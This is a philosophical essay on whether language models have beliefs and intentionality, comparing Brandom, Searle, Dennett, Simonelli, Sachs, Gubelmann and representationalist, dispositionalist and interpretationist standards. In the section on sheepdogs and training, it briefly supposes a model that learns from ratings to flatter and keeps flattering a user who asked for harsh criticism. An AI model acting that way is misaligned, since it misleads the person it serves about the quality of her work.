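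Grindrod thinks most attempts to decide whether a model's output is meaningful have used the wrong theories. They have used theories of how mental states come to be about something, rather than theories of how words do. Grindrod agrees that models are unlikely to have the mental kind of intentionality, but argues that this doesn't make their words meaningless, because using a word meaningfully depends on a language that already exists. The theories Grindrod applies to models include Ruth Millikan's account of linguistic meaning in terms of function and Gareth Evans's account of naming. Evans distinguishes the "producers" of a naming practice, who know the thing named and keep the practice going, from the "consumers", who rely on them. On his account, a model can use names but cannot be a producer.

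This describes a model's use of "Paris" well. It is harder to apply to "Marion Starlight", a name that had no producers until the model made it up. But for ordinary words, Grindrod's position is more plausible than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because it explains how a chatbot's sentence about Paris can be actually false, rather than false only within a pretence. So the claim about writers is largely right, in that a model's words mean what they do because of other people. This doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs of its own, just as it wouldn't for anyone who had learned a language.

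### Derived for Brandom and derived for Searle

The claim about scorekeepers has a consequence for animals. In *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, a discussion of Brandom's *Making It Explicit*, Laurier (2001) attributes to Brandom the view that only conceptual intentionality is original and that any intentionality in creatures without language is derived from it.

Laurier traces this to two ideas. One is that a state has content only if somebody treats it, or could treat it, as having content. The other is that an animal without language cannot treat anything as having content. It follows that the chimpanzee's inner state is about the food in the left box only because people, who can make claims, interpret it that way. Laurier suggests that, on this view, a system's intentionality may be original because the system can treat things as having content.

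It would not help Brandom to say that a system's intentionality is derived whenever it depends on another system's. As Laurier points out, human intentionality would then be derived too, since Brandom thinks people have it only as members of a community. On this view, a person alone on an island from birth could not make her noises count as claims.

Searle draws different distinctions. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, he compares three sentences. "I am now thirsty" describes a real state with intentionality of its own, since thirst involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is only a figure of speech, because the lawn merely resembles a thirsty person in needing water. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean "I am very thirsty", but it gets that meaning from the people who use French.

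The two views therefore classify the same cases differently:

| | On Brandom's view | On Searle's view |
|---|---|---|
| A person who says where the food is | Original, as a member of a community | Original, because she is conscious |
| A chimpanzee looking for the food | Derived from the people who interpret it | Original, if it is conscious |
| A language model that says where the food is | Depends on whether it can treat claims as claims | Derived from the people who use the language |

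Brandom says that animals have only "derived intentionality", while Searle uses the same phrase about machines. A critic who combines the two objections to dismiss both chimpanzees and models is using "derived" in two senses.

On Brandom's view, what matters is whether a model can treat a speaker as committed or entitled to something. It appears to do this when it writes that Ann had good grounds for her answer and Ben was guessing. Scorekeeping, for Brandom, is a practical skill. If a model stops using Ben's reports in its own reasoning once it learns that he was guessing, it has done more than produce sentences that people then treat as scorekeeping, which is all a critic might grant it. The only part of the claim about scorekeepers that still holds is that a model cannot give its own claims authority by itself. Nobody else can either, so this isn't a reason to deny that models have beliefs.

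### Whether only conscious states have content

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer also follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics have long replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to.

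Searle holds that intentionality depends on consciousness. On his view, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France because she could become conscious of that belief. His example of thirst makes the dependence look more obvious than it is. Being thirsty feels a certain way, so a lawn that feels nothing can't really be thirsty. Believing that Paris is in France doesn't feel like anything in particular, and it is less clear that the belief needs consciousness to be about Paris. The theories that explain a frog's inner state by its function also attribute content to that state without addressing whether the frog is conscious.

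Even if Searle is right, whether a machine can have beliefs depends on consciousness, and it makes no difference whether the machine learned every word from people or invented its own language. His argument shows only that language models have no beliefs if belief requires at least the potential for consciousness and they lack that potential.

### A vending machine, a robot and Alex's quarks

Daniel Dennett has attacked the idea of original intentionality itself. His paper *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with an example close to a chatbot, in which an encyclopedia is put into a computer and its index is turned into a system that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with somebody, but the system would still be a tool whose only goal was the artificial one of answering our questions correctly. Many people conclude that no machine could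 have intentionality like ours. Dennett says this line of thought is persuasive but isn't really an argument.

Dennett then considers an American vending machine that goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size can also put it into Q, and we call that a mistake because the owners built the machine to detect quarters. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama, which once had a coin, the quarter-balboa, that also put such machines into Q. A new owner installs it to accept those coins. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. When Dennett suggested discussing a vending machine, Jerry Fodor said the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

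Dennett thinks people are more complex versions of the vending machine. In his example, Jones sees a horse through his window and thinks "there's a horse". Someone then moves him to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, which Dennett calls "schmorses". Only trained biologists with special equipment can tell them from horses. When Jones sees one, he might be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. According to Dennett, Fodor and Searle believe there must be a fact about which he is thinking, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett sees no more need for such a fact here than in the case of the vending machine.

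To show where human intentionality comes from, Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating until 2401. She builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and move out of danger. Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans as things change, but its goals, however sophisticated, come from hers. Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection designed our bodies to preserve our genes, and that our intentionality is therefore derived if the robot's is.

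One difference is that the robot's designer had a goal, while nobody intended the results of natural selection. If derived intentionality has to come from another thinker, Dennett's argument doesn't show that ours is derived. But it does weaken the claim that something designed to serve an outside end can have no intentionality of its own. Nobody would be awake to interpret the robot for four centuries. If it took a salt flat for a lake and went there for water, it would be hard to argue that this was a mistake only because its sleeping owner would call it one.

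Cappelen and Dever make a similar argument about language models. They imagine that Alex thinks "quarks come in three colors". She could not have had this thought before she learned the word "quark", and her thought has its content because the sentence already had it. So the intentionality of her thought looks derived, but she still believes it. They say much the same about the beliefs she forms by sight, because evolution selected her visual system to represent what it does. If derived intentionality doesn't stop Alex from having beliefs, they argue, it doesn't stop a model from having them either.

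They also answer people who insist that Alex's intentionality is original. If it is original because she could decide to mean something else by her words, a model can do that too when asked, and "Marion Starlight" is a fair example. If it is original just because her beliefs are beliefs, they say we should draw the same conclusion about a model's beliefs. The second answer won't persuade a critic who thinks the model has no beliefs.

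The quark example is convincing because almost everyone who has beliefs about quarks got the word from somebody else. The vision argument depends on counting content as derived whenever it originates outside the system that has it, but Searle explicitly meant something else. As Cappelen and Dever note, he said that by "intrinsic" he meant real intentionality, as opposed to the mere appearance of it and to derived forms such as sentences and pictures. They reply that they know of no principled reason to group a model's states with sentences and pictures but Alex's with real intentionality. Searle could offer consciousness as a reason, but his objection would then again be about consciousness, not borrowing.

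### A child who learns every word from others

A six-year-old girl has learned every word she knows from other people. She has never been to Lisbon, but when she says that her grandmother lives there, she means the city because the adults who taught her its name meant it. Her parents treated what she said as claims before she could defend any of them. She plainly believes that her grandmother lives in Lisbon, and she will be upset if someone tells her that her grandmother has moved to Australia. So getting one's words, and one's standing as someone who makes claims, from other people does not rule out belief.

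The critic's best answer is that the girl had something of her own before she could talk. She recognised her grandmother, wanted to be picked up and knew her way round the house. When she learned the word "Lisbon", she could connect it with what she already knew about places and people. A language model starts with random weights and gets everything from text. On this view, the problem is that the model had nothing of its own before it began borrowing, rather than the borrowing itself.

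This is a different and better objection. It concerns what a speaker needs besides language, and we can't settle that by tracing where the language came from. The objection would apply equally to a model that had learned from text no person wrote, such as other machines' records, but not to a robot that had learned its way around a house before anyone taught it a word.

### Where content came from and who has it now

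It would be more accurate to say that the girl inherited her words than that she borrowed them. Someone who inherits a house owns it, even though other people built it and lived in it first. The girl could still think about Lisbon if she were the last person alive. A road sign, by contrast, would mean nothing if everyone forgot the rules of the road, because its meaning depends on people continuing to use it in a certain way.

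We can ask which of a model's states would still be about something if people stopped interpreting them, rather than who wrote the training text. Suppose a model controls a robot arm in a locked storeroom. It has read that the food is in the left box, and the resulting inner state sends the arm to that box. People outside then agree to swap the meanings of "left" and "right". If one of them finds a note the model has printed that reads "the food is in the left box", she will now take it to mean the other box. But the inner state will still send the arm to the same box, and whether the arm finds food will still depend on what is in that box. The swap changes what the note means to its readers but not how the inner state guides the arm.

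The state may still lack original intentionality. Perhaps finding food counts as success only because the owners want food, which would make the state more like Q than like the chimpanzee's inner state. But the example does show that we can't infer what a model's inner states are about, or whether they are about anything, from the borrowed meaning of its sentences. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, accepts that models' outputs are meaningful but doubts that it makes sense to say that models think. Someone could equally hold the reverse view, that a model has states with content although its sentences mean only what readers take them to mean.

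Looking inside a model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because researchers can lend content to its inner states too. Cappelen and Dever describe a method in which researchers choose one part of an image-recognition network and work out which picture would activate it most. If the picture looks like a dog's snout, they call that part a snout detector. But the picture is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers saw the snout in it. Cappelen and Dever compare this with discovering that whenever you think about Aristotle, the active neurons in your brain form the shape of Argentina. That would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

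Researchers can do better by changing a state and seeing what else changes. Suppose they alter the state that sends the arm to the left-hand box. If the arm goes to the right-hand box instead, and the model also starts to output that the food is on the right, plans a shorter route to it and rejects a report that the right-hand box is empty, then the state functions as a belief about where the food is. If only the wording of the model's answer changes, the researchers have probably found something that controls which word it prints.

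## Whether reason-giving can exist without animal purposes

Before printers began making books with raised letters for blind readers in the 1780s, almost everyone who could read could also see. Those books showed that reading doesn't depend on sight, because readers only need access to the letters, which touch can also provide. Giving reasons and having an animal's purposes have likewise gone together in every human speaker. To find out whether one depends on the other, we need to ask what purposes contribute to reason-giving and whether anything else could contribute it.

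Only creatures with purposes could have started the practice of giving reasons, but a later speaker might still learn it without having purposes. To exclude language models from the practice, a critic has to show that each speaker needs purposes of its own.

Critics often say that models lack sentience, but the word covers too many different things. Sambrotta explains Brandom's use of it as including conscious awareness, responsiveness to the surroundings and the flexible pursuit of needs. These amount to feeling, perception and goals, which can occur separately. A program that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones responds to colour but has no goals. On Okrent's account, a wasp has goals whether or not it feels anything. Someone dozing in a warm bath feels something without pursuing a goal. So an argument that models lack one of these doesn't show that they lack the others, or that the others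 matter.

### Learning the rules from text

Ryan Simonelli defends independence in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). The abstract, which appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, gives an argument along these lines:

1. To have a concept is to have mastered the inferential role of an expression.
2. Training on linguistic data is in principle enough for that mastery.
3. So a model trained only on such data could in principle have concepts and understand what it says.

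Neither premise is about goals or feelings. The argument covers only what is possible in principle, so we would have to test existing models to find out whether any of them has mastered the role of any word.

Colour words look like a counterexample, since it is hard to see how anyone could learn what "red" means from text alone. Simonelli can draw on his 2023 paper, which defends hyper-inferentialism, the view that relations among sentences are enough to give them meaning. Suppose a text-only model reads that a red ball is in front of Ann and that the light is good. Simonelli's rules treat any adult as able to perceive colours unless something suggests otherwise, so the model can infer that Ann sees that the ball is red. Because seeing is a way of knowing, it can also infer that she knows the ball is red.

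A speaker without eyes could apply all these rules. A model could learn from text that fog makes a report of colour less reliable, that a colour-blind witness can't settle whether a ball is red or green, and that "I saw it" answers a challenge better than "somebody told me". On this view, such inferences are what seeing contributes to the meaning of "red". Mastering only a few of them wouldn't be enough to grasp the concept. Simonelli mentions Sellars's remark that in an important sense nobody has any concept of the observable properties of objects without having all such concepts, but doubts that a claim this radical is true. A model does at least learn the whole vocabulary together.

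However, the 2023 paper explains what meanings are, not how anyone acquires them. In a note, Simonelli considers Michael Dummett's idea that an outsider could acquire concepts by learning a full theory of meaning, and says it isn't clear that an inferentialist has to accept this. He can consistently hold that a model could pick up a practice from a vast number of examples, since that is different from learning a theory of it. But the second premise of the 2026 argument still needs separate support. Sambrotta would reject the premise because he thinks that training on text produces only statistical patterns. He agrees that models lack sentience but bases his case on accountability, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that reason-giving needs an animal's purposes.

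The philosopher David Chalmers asks a similar question about the senses in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines a "pure thinker/talker", which can produce and understand language but has no senses beyond that. It could acquire many more concepts than a being that only thought, though it would lack the fully sensory understanding of "red" that someone with colour vision has. If such a being is possible, a lack of senses does not by itself rule out thought. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are such beings, and he points out that whether text counts as sensory input depends on the definition of a sense.

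That last point matters for Simonelli's account, because he suggests that anyone who reports on something she perceives can also refer to it as "this". A text-only model can follow Ann when she says "this is red", but it can't say "this is red" of any ball, though it can say "this sentence has no verb" about something a user has typed. In that respect it is like someone with very limited perception, who perceives only letters.

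### Answering to something besides other claims

In John McDowell's well-known phrase, speakers whose claims were constrained only by other claims would be "spinning in the void". Simonelli expects critics to bring this charge against hyper-inferentialism, and he has two replies. The first is that what "red" means is different from how someone finds out that a ball is red. People find out by looking, and a woman alone in a room is entitled to say what she sees there even though nobody is keeping track of her claims. The second is that things outside language help to explain why we have the rules we do. We treat "it's a ball" as ruling out "it's a cube" partly because we respond to balls and cubes when we use those words, and nothing is both.

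More surprisingly, he thinks that nothing in the world is really red as we conceive of it, and that we respond to some complicated set of other properties when we call things red. If so, eyesight doesn't put people in touch with redness either. But it still puts them in touch with those other properties, which a text-only model can't respond to.

Both replies to McDowell are about speakers who can see. A text-only model never becomes entitled to a claim by looking at a ball. Its rules are connected with balls only through the people it learned them from, who had responded to balls. If all the people died and text-only models went on exchanging claims about balls, the models could still apply every rule, but none could find out that a ball had faded since a person last looked at it. Simonelli's theory therefore makes a good case that one speaker can do without sight if others can see, but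 it gives no reason to think that a whole community could.

Sachs asks for more than this. Like McDowell, he thinks that thought must answer to a world that people discover rather than make up, and in his view people meet this demand through their bodies. Someone who says that the food is in the left box can reach in and find out that she is wrong, whatever anyone else says. Sachs developed this view to explain human thought, so applying it to a text-only model is an inference from his theory. If the model outputs "the food is in the left box", only another sentence, such as "the box is empty", would count against this claim. The model could weigh that sentence against others, but it couldn't feel inside the box. Its claims would therefore answer only to other claims, and it would lack discursive intentionality of the human kind.

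A defender might reply that the network did meet resistance during training, whenever it predicted the wrong next word. But those were mistakes about the text. If a document says the food is in the left box when it isn't, a network that predicts the sentence perfectly has made no mistake by the standard of its training.

How far this counts against the model depends on whether the model itself must have contact with the world or only its community must. If the community's contact is enough, the model can rely on what people see and do, as everyone relies on other people for claims about ancient Rome. Sachs's more recent view suggests a stricter answer. He now calls the bodily and the discursive two dimensions of intentionality. A box can get wider without getting taller, but a box with no width has no volume. If intentionality is similar, a system with no bodily dimension has no intentionality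 at all.

The comparison with a box proves nothing by itself, but people do seem to learn from bodily contact that a claim can be wrong even if everybody accepts it, and they can use that lesson when they talk about Rome. Text contains plenty of stories with the same lesson. A model that can distinguish Ann, who had good grounds and was wrong, from Ben, who guessed and was right, seems to have learned at least part of this lesson from such stories. A critic influenced by Sachs would have to explain what the model is still missing and why more stories couldn't supply it.

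*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more optimistic about connecting a model's internal states and outputs to the world. It argues that this grounding problem is solvable in principle, and that developers have arguably solved it already in some cases. It does not claim that models understand anything or have any conception of truth and falsity. So even if its argument succeeds, a model's states might be about boxes without the model grasping that a claim about boxes could be wrong.

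### What pictures and tools add

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. If a user sends one a photograph of the open boxes, it can report where the food is without being told. On Brandom's account, an observation requires a reliable response and a grasp of what the response is a reason for, and neither obviously requires wanting anything. Such a model can therefore take Ann's place in Simonelli's rules. A user can treat it as a capable perceiver of colours, stop doing so if it keeps calling orange balls red, and ask it what follows from its report.

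For Sachs, perception depends on how the perceiver could move, so a photograph does not provide it. Somebody else chose the camera's position, and the model can't move left to see behind the lid. If it could steer the camera, it could look again when its first report seemed doubtful. But steering a camera to get a better view is already pursuing a goal, so perception in Sachs's sense is harder to separate from goals than perception in Brandom's.

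Tools give a model a way to check its claims about computer code, as a steerable camera would for claims about boxes. Suppose a model says that a program crashes because of a missing bracket. If it can run the program, it can add the bracket, run it again and get the same crash. The result reaches the model as text, but nobody asserted it, and nobody could have changed it by arguing. The model's claims about code, at least, can therefore be checked against something besides other claims. The model also seems to have done something to test them.

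### Gubelmann's case against machine action

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann denies that language models can do anything in the relevant sense. His argument, in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from a few marginal uses, to use language is to act. Someone who asserts, asks or promises is doing something.
2. Acting requires intentions.
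3. Only autonomous organisms have intentions, and a language model is a mechanism that depends on others for its purposes.
4. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

The third step relies on Kant's distinction between living things and a watch. A tree grows its own leaves, which help to keep it alive, whereas a watch doesn't make or repair its own wheels and gets its purpose from the watchmaker. Gubelmann's title includes "for now" because he thinks language models have taken a first step from mechanism towards self-organisation, so he leaves open that later systems might become agents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models have the intentions language requires, but they are concerned with intentions about what words mean. Gubelmann's argument, if it works, excludes every kind of intention, including the intention to repair a program.

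A tree is an organism but has no intentions, so being an organism can't be enough for having them. An organism with intentions must have something more, most likely the flexible pursuit of goals that Okrent and Bennett describe. Gubelmann's view also requires that being alive is necessary for having intentions. But a patient kept alive by machines after her heart and lungs have failed can still tell a nurse where her glasses are. Gubelmann can reply that she is still a living thing, but he would then have to explain what being alive contributes to her telling the nurse, beyond keeping her in existence.

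The evidence that AI systems pursue goals flexibly is much stronger than it was when Gubelmann wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

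These are hours of human work, so they measure how hard a task is and only indirectly how long a system keeps at it. But a programmer can rarely finish a five-hour task by following steps she already knew. She tries something, finds that it fails and tries something else, and a system that completes the same task will usually have to do the same. Searching a manual, editing a file and rerunning a test have little in common except that they help get the program working. Bennett looks for this kind of unity when he distinguishes a genuine goal from what a thermostat does.

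The network is always computing its next word, so a critic could object that a single mechanical account covers all this behaviour. It does, in the same way that muscle contraction covers everything the chimpanzee does, but it doesn't explain why the system opened the manual after the second crash and not after the first.

### Whether the goals are the system's own

The critic can accept that there is a goal but say that it belongs to someone else, because a user told the system to repair the program and developers had trained it to do what users ask. But a goal can come from outside and still be one's own. Natural selection is the reason chimpanzees pursue food, and we still regard getting food as the chimpanzee's goal.

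Developers, unlike natural selection, have purposes, so sheepdogs are a better comparison. Farmers bred them to round up sheep, but a young sheepdog with no sheep may try to herd ducks or children, even though this doesn't help the farmer. Training a model resembles breeding because people keep what serves them, but both can produce behaviour that doesn't. Suppose that developers train a model on people's ratings and it learns to flatter. If it goes on flattering a user who has asked for harsh criticism, its behaviour serves neither her nor the developers. We can't explain what it is aiming at by pointing to what the developers want.

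The goal of repairing a program is less firmly attached to the system. It comes from an instruction, and tomorrow the same model will work just as hard to undo the repair if someone asks. In this respect the model is like an employee who runs errands without caring how they turn out. Such an employee still has intentions. If she is driving to the post office for her boss, she intends to get there and will look for another route if the road is closed. She also has her own reason for running errands, such as her wages. The model's nearest equivalent is its disposition to do what users ask, which lasts from one conversation to the next.

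The objection that nothing is at stake for the model is harder to answer. A chimpanzee that never finds food will die, while a model that fails to repair a program is no worse off. Okrent ties an organism's goals to the process by which it stays alive, so on his definition the model has no goals of its own. Millikan requires only a suitable history of selection, and training may provide one. Herding ducks doesn't feed the sheepdog, and we can say what it is trying to do with them without mentioning food. This is some reason to think that a particular goal can be a system's own without serving its survival. But the sheepdog, like any animal, has to eat to survive, so the comparison gives no reason to think that something with no survival to secure could have goals at all.

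Even if a programming system has its own goals, they bear on only part of what it says. When it searches for a file, its state about where the file is can succeed or fail by the standard of that search. When the same system explains how lions hunt, it isn't pursuing anything to do with lions, and neither are most people who talk about them. So if reason-giving requires purposes, a speaker needs some purposes, but not one for every subject she can discuss.

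### Whether a speaker has to feel anything

Okrent argues that only creatures with goals can follow rules, but he assumes that correction works by reward and punishment. Developers also speak of rewarding a model, but they mean that an algorithm changes the model's weights, whether or not the model wants anything. Correction can therefore change how a system behaves without satisfying any desire. Okrent could reply that this is adjustment, not correction, because the model doesn't care about the outcome. But if caring means feeling something, he would need more than his own account of goals, because on that account plants have goals too.

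An article in Communications of the ACM argues more directly that feeling is needed, at least for promises. It holds that language models cannot yet take part in making promises and accepting requests, partly because they have no body with which to carry out future actions, and partly because they are not emotionally susceptible to the breakdowns that follow a broken promise. The first reason has become weaker, because a system without a body can now say that it will send a report on Friday and then send it, if it has access to a calendar and an email account. Emotional susceptibility doesn't seem necessary for promising, because a man who feels no guilt can still break a promise, which requires having made one.

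Feeling matters even less to most of the other arguments. Sachs's demand, as applied to a text-only model, is for contact with the world, and a steerable camera or a robot's hand would do much to meet it. Gubelmann's argument is about intentions and life, so a system with excellent cameras would still fail his condition if it were a mechanism. Searle's argument does require feeling, or at least consciousness, because he ties all content to consciousness. Cameras, tools and completed tasks would not satisfy him without it. A critic who would still deny beliefs to a robot that maintained itself, looked for its own power supply and could say why it had gone left is in Searle's position, and is no longer objecting to a lack of purposes.

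## What other standards of belief say, and who the believer would be

Many philosophers would decide whether a robot believes that the food is in the left box without asking it for a reason. Some would look for a state inside it that represents the food as being there. Others would watch what it does, or work out which beliefs they need to attribute to it in order to predict its next move. With a language model, it is also unclear what these standards should apply to, because one trained network takes part in thousands of conversations at once and can play many characters.

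### An inner state with the right content and use

Representationalists hold that beliefs are inner states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the condition in roughly this form:

*A system believes that p if it has an inner state that represents p and plays the right causal role in the system.*

The causal role matters because many states that represent things aren't beliefs. Someone who imagines that the food is in the left box represents it as being there, but she isn't mistaken if the box is empty. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point about language models. A belief is correct only if it is true, but other representations need not meet that standard, so a model could represent a great deal about the world without believing any of it.

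There is good evidence that at least one small system has inner representations. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using a probe, they could then read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered this activity to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the activity carried information about the board, and the network used it. Later work suggests that the network relies on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent picture of the board.

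Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more a state needs before we should call it belief-like. They are looking for a state with which a model marks sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
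- Coherence: these readings are roughly consistent, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to sentences built with "and" or "not".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to settle what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a belief. One probe scored over 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". It had apparently learned to detect something that only correlates with truth in simple sentences. Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state. In an invented example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers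 shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

Accuracy and uniformity seem to be partly requirements for finding beliefs, not for having them. A person whose teachers taught her false history still has beliefs about history. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring reasonable beliefs might be more appealing philosophically than requiring true ones, but they choose truth because it is easier to test and helps to explain a model's success. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another might still have beliefs, but researchers would have trouble reading them.

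### A pattern of behaviour and the best interpretation

Dispositionalists look at what a system does and would do:

*A system believes that p if it is disposed to behave as if p.*

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a broader version, on which a person who believes that p must fit closely enough the stereotype of someone with that belief. The stereotype covers how she would feel and act and what she would conclude. The nervous passenger who judges that flying is safe but grips the armrest fits the stereotype only in some ways, so there may be no simple answer to whether she believes it.

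Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Daniel Dennett calls the method the "intentional stance". We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a version of this view to language models in 2025. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report their condition:

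*A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.*

The attributed beliefs and desires must also be coherent and fairly simple. Otherwise we could "explain" anything a system did by inventing a new desire for each action.

Chalmers offers a way to use this method without settling what belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we converse with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that interpretationists define belief this way, whereas Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means. Two engineers can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes that a file is missing while disagreeing about whether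 it believes anything. But the word applies very widely, and even the heat-seeking missile that Davidson discussed arguably has a quasi-belief about where the plane is.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the standards to the belief that the food is in the left box. The chat model has read an account of the food being hidden and can only reply in text. The last system has read the same account and also controls a robot arm beside the boxes. Quasi-belief has no row because its entries would be the same as those for interpretationism.

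| | Chimpanzee | Parrot | Chat model | Model with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-giving | No | No | Yes, if it handles challenges well | Yes, if it handles challenges well |
| Representational | Probably | No | Open | Open, but easier to test |
| Dispositional | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Interpretationist | Yes | No | Yes, within a conversation | Yes, on stronger evidence |

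The standards agree about the parrot because its sentence is connected only with its reward. If the parrot also flew to the left box whenever it was hungry, every standard except reason-giving would credit it with the belief, as with the chimpanzee, but its sentence would play no part in that judgment.

The chimpanzee fails the reason-giving standard because it makes no claims. It meets the interpretationist standard because we can predict what it will do in new situations by supposing that it wants the food and thinks the food is in the left box. The representational entry is "probably" because the evidence for an inner state comes from behaviour, such as the chimpanzee giving up a choice when its basis fails, and nobody has located the state. The dispositional entry is "mostly" because the chimpanzee searches as a believer would but won't tell anyone where the food is or conclude that the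 keeper lied.

The standards differ most on the chat model. A representationalist wants to know how it produces its answers, because two models could give the same replies even if only one had a state representing where the food was. A dispositionalist will notice that the model advises people to open the left box but never opens it, and shows no sign of disappointment if the box is empty. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text offers plenty of room for action, and that a person who lived entirely in text could still have beliefs. That seems right, but we would expect such a person to care about some of what she read, and Schwitzgebel's stereotype of belief includes such reactions.

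An interpretationist can predict most of the chat model's replies by supposing that it believes the account and wants to help. The main difficulty is instability: a small change in wording can change what a model does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would doubt that he had learned arithmetic. But they add that a wrong answer doesn't always show that a belief is missing. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah's ark. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models now answer differently worded questions fairly consistently, so instability is a weaker objection to them than to older models.

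Adding an arm matters most on the dispositional standard. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that belief is closely tied to behaviour and that a bare network doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system. He thinks talk of belief needs fewer caveats as these systems become more sophisticated. For an interpretationist, the arm's movements are further behaviour that the attributed belief has to predict. A representationalist should think that connecting the arm doesn't affect whether the model has the belief, unless it changes how the model uses its inner state. But the arm gives researchers another effect to look for when they alter that state.

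*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which largely don't. It counts belief and desire as shallow and suggests that a system can have them to different degrees and in different respects. One reason to accept this view is that people attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. The distinction is also more useful than concluding that each standard picks out a different thing and that "belief" is just a loose name for all of them.

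But how a system works inside must matter to some extent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. It could defend and withdraw claims about the boxes perfectly and would still seem to believe nothing. This is a problem for both the reason-giving and dispositional standards, because they judge a system by what it does. Language models aren't machines of this kind, since they write text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. We can know this without finding a single internal state that marks sentences as true. So the reason-giving test requires some evidence about how a model produces its answers, but less than Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

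### What the belief would belong to

If one user's story puts the food in the left box and another's puts it in the right, the same network will tell them different things. It would be odd to say that the network believes both. Beckmann and Butlin set out several other things that might hold a belief:

- The hardware that runs the network. But one conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.
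- The network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware, which they call a "virtual instance".
- The whole conversation, or "thread", even if the company switches to a different network halfway through.
- A character, or "persona", that the network adopts.

Chalmers rejects the network as the believer and prefers the thread, partly because the network is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that also favours the conversation. Helton holds that a believer ought to change a belief when faced with strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't, so a believer must be able to make such changes. The network's weights stay fixed, and only what happens within a conversation can respond to new evidence.

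Jonathan Birch thinks that no believer lasts through even a single conversation. A model computes its output one token at a time, and Birch argues that little connects each step to the next apart from the transcript and the unchanged weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes much information from its earlier processing to later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st step draws on 64,000 connections to earlier steps. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which it finished with "a starving rabbit".

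If the company switched networks just after the words "His hunger", the new network would have to read the transcript and make its own plan, so it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of network probably brings a new mind, which favours the virtual instance over the thread as the believer. That is reasonable if beliefs are inner states. On the reason-giving standard, the thread seems the better candidate, because the new network can defend or withdraw claims in the transcript. A solicitor who takes over a case can likewise defend or withdraw claims in her predecessor's letters without knowing her predecessor's thoughts.

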